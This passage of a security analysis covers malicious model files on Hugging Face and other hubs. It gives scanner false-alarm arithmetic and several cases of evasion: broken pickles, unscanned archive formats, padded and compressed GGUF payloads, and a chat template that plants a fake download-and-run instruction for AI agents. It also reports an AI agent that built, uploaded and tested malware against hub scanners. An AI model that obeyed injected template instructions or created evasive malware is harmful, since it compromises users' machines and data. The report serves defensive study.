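PickleScan did well on the 336 files, but one in four of them was malicious. On a hub, the proportion is far lower.

Suppose that people upload a million files and one in 10,000 is malicious. ModelShield found about four per 10,000 on Hugging Face, but many of those had names that suggest tests by researchers. If PickleScan performs as it did in the test, its results will be:

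| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Files uploaded | 100 | 999,900 |
| Share flagged | 94.0% (79 of 84) | 6.35% (16 of 252) |
| Alarms | about 94 | about 63,500 |

Only one flagged file in about 676 would be malicious, for a total of 94. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each flagged file, checking them all would take nearly six people a full year.

Improving PickleScan's detection rate would hardly change this. Catching every malicious file would add only six true alarms to the 94, whereas lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove more than 62,000 false alarms. Hub operators therefore have good reason to value a tool like ModelShield, even though it caught far fewer of the malicious files in the test.

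ModelShield's real false positive rate is uncertain, however. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of 252 such files, and would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless uploads. The hub scan suggests a much lower rate, since Ali and Case describe 41 confirmed detections among 145,000 models and mention no false positives.

A hub could run PickleScan, then use ModelShield to decide which alarms to review first. One copy of ModelShield could process all 63,600 flagged files in about 13 days. Reviewers would start with the models that did something harmful. The hub should not clear the rest automatically, because some could contain dormant payloads.

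### Why popular models gave no false alarms

PickleScan flagged none of the 3,000 popular text-generation models that Pradhan and colleagues scanned. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 6.35% rate, because the two tests used very different files.

In the DynaHug paper, by the same three researchers, PickleScan also flagged none of the 2,025 harmless text-generation models. The researchers took the most-liked models and downloaded only the weights file, `pytorch_model.bin`, which mostly contains tensors and seldom uses `getattr`, unlike some of the models that Kellas and colleagues chose.

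The DynaHug researchers also skipped any file that Hugging Face had marked unsafe, which removed files that PickleScan was likely to flag. This probably had little effect on the text-generation models, because it removed only two of the top 3,000.

Even an ordinary language model's repository can contain a file that causes a false alarm. Ohayon and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's Transformers library automatically saves a training settings file that uses `getattr`. A test that downloads only the weights misses this file.

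Other samples give very different rates:

| Harmless files in the sample | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Popular text-generation models (Pradhan and colleagues) | 0 of 3,000 | 0% |
| Recent, popular pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result (Qin and colleagues) | 21 of 8,859 | 0.24% |
| Models from 16 libraries (Kellas and colleagues) | 16 of 252 | 6.35% |
| Files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe or had no valid result for (Qin and colleagues) | 177 of 706 | 25.1% |
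| SafePickle's own collection (Ohayon and colleagues) | 648 of 648 | 100% |

The second row uses Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels, and files without one are assumed to be harmless. The fourth seems to include PickleScan's milder "suspicious" warnings. In the last row, PickleScan flagged every harmless file, which suggests the researchers had collected files that already carried warnings. Each figure depends on which files the researchers chose and which warnings they counted, so none can be taken as PickleScan's overall false positive rate.

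The second row is probably the best guide to the false-alarm rate for popular models on a hub. At 0.24%, a million uploads with 100 malicious files among them would produce about 2,400 false alarms, or about 24 for each malicious file, which a small team could review. Less popular models may well have a higher rate, since they include more students' exercises and files from specialised libraries.

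## Malicious models found on public hubs

Malicious models are rare on public hubs, but several that researchers found in 2025 and 2026 had passed Hugging Face's scans. If these cases are typical, attackers who use model files now have to design them to evade detection, as malware writers have long done to get past antivirus programs.

### Why an attacker would test a file first

PickleScan and ModelScan are free, so an attacker can run both on a file in private and keep changing it until neither flags it. Commercial scanners are harder to test against this way, but an attacker can upload the file under a throwaway account and read the labels that Hugging Face displays. Researchers have published enough gadgets and unusual containers to make these changes easy.

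The benefit is harder to judge. A warning should deter some people, but it doesn't block the download, and many users never see it. A flag probably hurts the attacker more by attracting security companies, which report malicious files to the hub. It also keeps the file out of companies that block flagged models.

If this reasoning is right, attackers who want victims will nearly always test their files with free scanners, so few malicious models on Hugging Face should contain a payload that those scanners detect.

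### Pickles that passed the scanners

The best-known evasive models are the nullifAI files, which ReversingLabs described in February 2025. The company found two Hugging Face repositories with malicious PyTorch models that the hub had not marked as unsafe. The models' payload opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

The files used 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The pickles inside were also broken, with the payload at the beginning and invalid instructions soon after it.

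ReversingLabs tested whether damaging a pickle file was enough to evade PickleScan. It built a harmless pickle that wrote a text file, then inserted one invalid instruction just before the end. PickleScan warned about the intact pickle but only reported an error for the broken one. Python also reported an error when loading the broken pickle, but only after writing the text file.

The company reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickles.

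ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a trial of a new method. They did not imitate a popular model, and one repository's name was a long row of zeros. PyTorch's ordinary loading function also could not open the files because they were 7z archives, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. The files are good evidence that somebody was working on evasion, but they were poorly suited to infecting users.

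The other repository was called `ballr7`. In 2024 JFrog reported a reverse shell in a model from an account called `baller423`, and *Models Are Codes* later described a similar one in a model called `baller10`. Nobody has shown a connection, but the same person may have come back with a version that was harder to detect, or somebody may have copied the idea.

The remote-control model that Ali and Case found in March 2026 was more convincingly disguised, as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory about the model, explains that its payload was an ordinary operating system command in plain text. Scanners have recognised such commands for years, but they did not open the older type of PyTorch archive that contained this one. After three days, the hub's scans showed "No issue" or were still queued.

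The uploader changed the repository 12 times in two days, including five times within 11 minutes. According to the advisory, this pattern suggests that the attacker was working on the payload. The attacker may have been watching the scan results or fixing a payload that didn't work.

### Malware in a repository's scripts

Later in 2026, the attacks with the highest download counts did not use pickle. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page included instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

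The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report.

Most of this attacker's evasion took place on the victim's computer, where the program looked for signs of a virtual machine and tried to disable Windows security features. The script in the repository fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site and contained no malware itself, so the attacker could change the malware without uploading anything new to the hub.

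A second fake Qwen2 campaign began in September, with no reported link to the March model. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, according to the Russian news article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards.

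The payload was in Python files that came with the model. If the user had set `trust_remote_code`, it ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository, `qwen2-tiny`, contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a Linux system process. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the related accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 28 October, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners on Hugging Face checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and neither flagged the Python code as harmful. Hugging Face had blocked the main repository by the time of the article, but a copy under another account was still available.

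Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. Companies mirror whole hubs, and researchers download models in bulk to scan them, so the counts can include machines that never run the model. The attacker's earnings give a better idea of the damage. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

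In November an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, carried out a smaller attack. JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the models itself, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

On 24 November the agent published a fake Llama model containing code that steals passwords and access keys. It hid copies of the code in Python files and in two pickle files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys to Hugging Face. JFrog learned so much about the agent because of this leak.

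Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model with no weights, so a pickle scan had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Checking whether a repository's weights match its listed settings might have caught several of these fakes. The March model's file was 10.2 kilobytes, although a Qwen2 model with the settings it listed would need about 300 megabytes. `qwen2-tiny` and the agent's second model had no weights. Many harmless repositories also lack weights. *Models Are Codes* found only a description and a version-control file in 133,058 of 705,991 repositories. But a repository with model settings and loading code but no weights is more unusual. An attacker could defeat the check by copying a real model's weights, so it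 would mainly catch careless attackers.

### Programs hidden in GGUF files

GGUF is a popular format for running language models on a personal computer. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and settings, and no pickle data. One of the settings is a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model receives. The software that runs the model executes the template in a restricted environment, where it cannot start other programs but can still add text to the model's input that the user never sees.

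*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

An account called Mir2k published two of them, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Both were working models advertised as "uncensored", with a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. It did nothing until somebody extracted and ran it.

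On 26 November, days after the uploads, Mir2k added a trigger by changing both chat templates so that the model began every reply with a command. A user who pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would extract and start the hidden program. Copies downloaded before that date contained the program but no trigger, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026).

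The other account, timdedid, published three models intended for AI agents that can run commands. If a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. People who only chatted with the models were in no danger. However, Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that most people who run such models can see little of what instructions a template passes to the model.

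Mir2k clearly designed its files to evade detection. In one, it put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that checks only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, it compressed the program so that antivirus signatures would not match. It also left the templates clean at first. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files, but this is a weak test of pickle scanners, which are not built to find a Windows program in a GGUF file.

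*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later disabled all five repositories. The download count had reached 2,807 by 28 November. A copy of one timdedid model was still available that day in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally.

### What the larger searches found

The case reports all describe attacks that got past at least some scanners. Larger searches have found many malicious models that use no evasion techniques.

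*Models Are Codes* describes a tool called MalHug, which Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran for over three months in 2024 on its own copy of Hugging Face. MalHug found 91 malicious models among 705,991, about 1.3 per 10,000. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The oldest dated from March 2022 and the newest from June 2024.

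Most of the pickle payloads were probably easy to recognise. In the paper's main results, 68 of the 78 uses of risky pickle functions other than `getattr` were calls to `exec`, `eval` or a function that runs operating system commands. Any of the free scanners should detect these calls in an ordinary pickle, so an attacker who had tested the file with one would have known to change it.

Some uploaders may not have meant to harm anyone. The researchers reviewed the 91 models by hand and classed some as proofs of concept that did no direct harm. Others were ambiguous. An account called `star23` had uploaded ten models with reverse shells, labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them. The models still connected to outside servers when loaded, so anyone who ignored the warning would have been exposed.

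An earlier search by JFrog had a similar result. HITB (2024), quoting Ars Technica, reports that JFrog found roughly 100 models with hidden and unwanted behaviour. JFrog considered ten of them "truly malicious", and most of the others appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. The most alarming model, which contained `baller423`'s reverse shell, may also have been research. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, that model and many of the others seemed to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network.

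The more recent search by Ali and Case also found few clear attacks. They confirmed 41 malicious models in spring 2026 and describe two of them as real-world malware.

Not all pickle attacks are harmless. Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install programs for controlling victims' computers. Researchers demonstrating a known danger have no reason to hide their payloads, so their demonstrations can't show whether criminals need to hide theirs.

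### How the method of searching affects the count

Researchers can count only the malicious models they find, and their search method affects which ones they find. MalHug used Fickling and ModelScan to select suspicious models for further analysis. A payload that neither tool flagged would probably not have been analysed further, so the 91 models MalHug found would mostly carry payloads that scanners can detect.

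Suppose a hub has 100 malicious models, 40 of which evade ordinary scanners. A search whose first filter catches 95% of the plain payloads and 10% of the evasive ones will find 57 plain models and four evasive ones. Evasive models will seem to make up about 7% of the malicious models on the hub, when the true figure is 40%.

Case reports have the opposite bias. Security companies write about the malicious models that everybody else missed, partly because such a discovery advertises their own product, and have little reason to report one that PickleScan flagged within minutes of its upload. Someone who read only these reports would conclude that nearly every attacker evades scanners.

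Bug bounties also make it harder to tell which files are real attacks, because they pay people to create evasive ones. For example, the Hugging Face repository *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc* holds a deliberately malicious file that somebody submitted to Protect AI's bounty programme and that, according to its description, evades a scanner. Access to such files is restricted, but an automated search that could open one might count it as an attack even though it has no victims.

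Ali and Case avoid part of the problem because they judged models by their behaviour, without first filtering them through a static scanner. PickleScan missed 18 of their 41 models, which suggests that undetected payloads are much more common than MalHug's results imply. But only two of the 41 were real-world malware, so the result mainly reflects how testers behave. A scanner can also miss a payload that its author did not try to hide, for instance because the scanner does not support the file format.

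Malspark's scan had much wider coverage, but it looked for specific tricks in GGUF files. The five models it found are the ones that used those tricks, and the same 3.27 million repositories could contain other malware. No search so far would have found a payload that evades static scanners and also stays dormant when a researcher runs it.

The available evidence therefore isn't enough to estimate what share of attackers design for evasion. Some do, but many malicious files on Hugging Face contained no evasion techniques, at least until mid-2024. The incentive to evade has probably grown since then, because Hugging Face has added the Protect AI and JFrog scanners. Most of MalHug's models date from before that change.

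### Whether pickle scanning moved the attacks

The cases since 2025 could suggest that attackers have left pickle for other parts of the repository because of the scanners.

| Reported | Where the payload was | What the victim had to do | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Broken pickle in a 7z archive | Unpack the archive and load the pickle | Not published |
| March 2026 | Pickle in an older PyTorch archive | Load the pickle | 108 |
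| May 2026 | Script that fetched malware from elsewhere | Run the script | About 244,000, probably inflated |
| October 2026 | Python files | Allow the repository's code to run | 28,412 for the most popular |
| November 2026 (AI agent) | Python files, and at first also pickles | Allow the repository's code to run, or load a pickle unsafely | No known victims |
| November 2026 (GGUF) | End of the file and the chat template | Paste a command, or let an agent run commands | 2,428 |

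The agent's two models are the most direct sign of such a change, because the same account stopped using pickle within hours. ThreatRoundup does not report why. The switch to Python files got around both the pickle scan and the weights-only loading in up-to-date copies of PyTorch, which would have refused the agent's pickles, so either may have been the reason.

That default is at least as good an explanation for the wider pattern as scanning is. A pickle that evades every scanner still fails if the victim's loader rejects it, so attackers would have a reason to try other formats even if nobody scanned pickles. Pickles also have fewer potential victims than before. Fewer than one in ten of the popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues counted contained a pickle-based model, and an attacker who wants to infect home computers will reach more of them with GGUF.

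Attackers were already using methods other than pickle files when pickle scanning was much weaker. MalHug found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts, which Hugging Face's software ran by default at the time. One collected details of the victim's computer and sent them to a remote server. The Keras models in the same collection ran code from a Lambda layer.

Scanning probably contributed to the change, since a payload in a Python file avoids the checks Hugging Face has spent the most effort on. But six cases, found by different companies using different methods, are not enough to separate the effect of scanning from the effects of safer loaders and new formats. A better test would run one detector on every file in the repositories uploaded over several years.

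Attackers have many alternatives to pickle files. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code on the victim's machine. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026) reports that the attack worked even when the user had refused to run the repository's own code. A user who had avoided pickles and followed Hugging Face's advice would still have been vulnerable.

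### Which attackers have to evade scanners

An attacker who wants to get a malicious pickle into a company that blocks flagged or unscanned models must evade detection, because a single alarm ends the attack. The attacker may also have to get past a restricted loader. Such an attacker has a strong reason to test the file against the free scanners first.

An attacker who uploads a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face and waits for strangers to load it benefits from evading scanners but doesn't strictly need to, because some people will load a flagged file. Testing a file against the scanners takes so little effort that a competent attacker would do it anyway. An AI agent reduces that effort further, because it can build a model, upload it, read the scan results and try again without a person's help.

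Attackers who persuade people to run a script or paste a command have much less need to evade model scanners. The fake OpenAI repository depended on a believable page and a high place on the trending list, and the security software it had to evade was on the victim's computer. The October campaign depended on users allowing a stranger's code to run. That code only had to be unfamiliar to the hub's scanners, and there is no public evidence that the attacker adjusted it to evade them.

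Some criminals use a hub only for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator distributed malware through Hugging Face and later saved stolen data in private datasets there. The victims installed the package from another site and never loaded a model, so the hub's warnings about models could not have protected them.

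An attacker has no scanner to evade on a hub that doesn't scan uploads, and a model that one hub removes may stay up on another, as the copy on Ollama did. Attacks through Python files also transfer easily between hubs, since Siddiq and colleagues describe the same danger from untrusted code on Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

If scanners were a serious obstacle, attackers should prefer hubs with weaker checks. Nearly all the known cases are on Hugging Face, which runs five scans, but researchers also search there the most. Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* found two cases of real-world malware in 105,000 Hugging Face models and none in 40,000 models from ModelScope and Kaggle. The lack of cases on the two smaller hubs is weak evidence about real attacks, because even if malware were as common there as on Hugging Face, a search of that size would find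 none almost half the time.

Hugging Face has by far the most models and probably the most potential victims. For most attackers, reaching those victims seems worth the small effort of evading its scanners.
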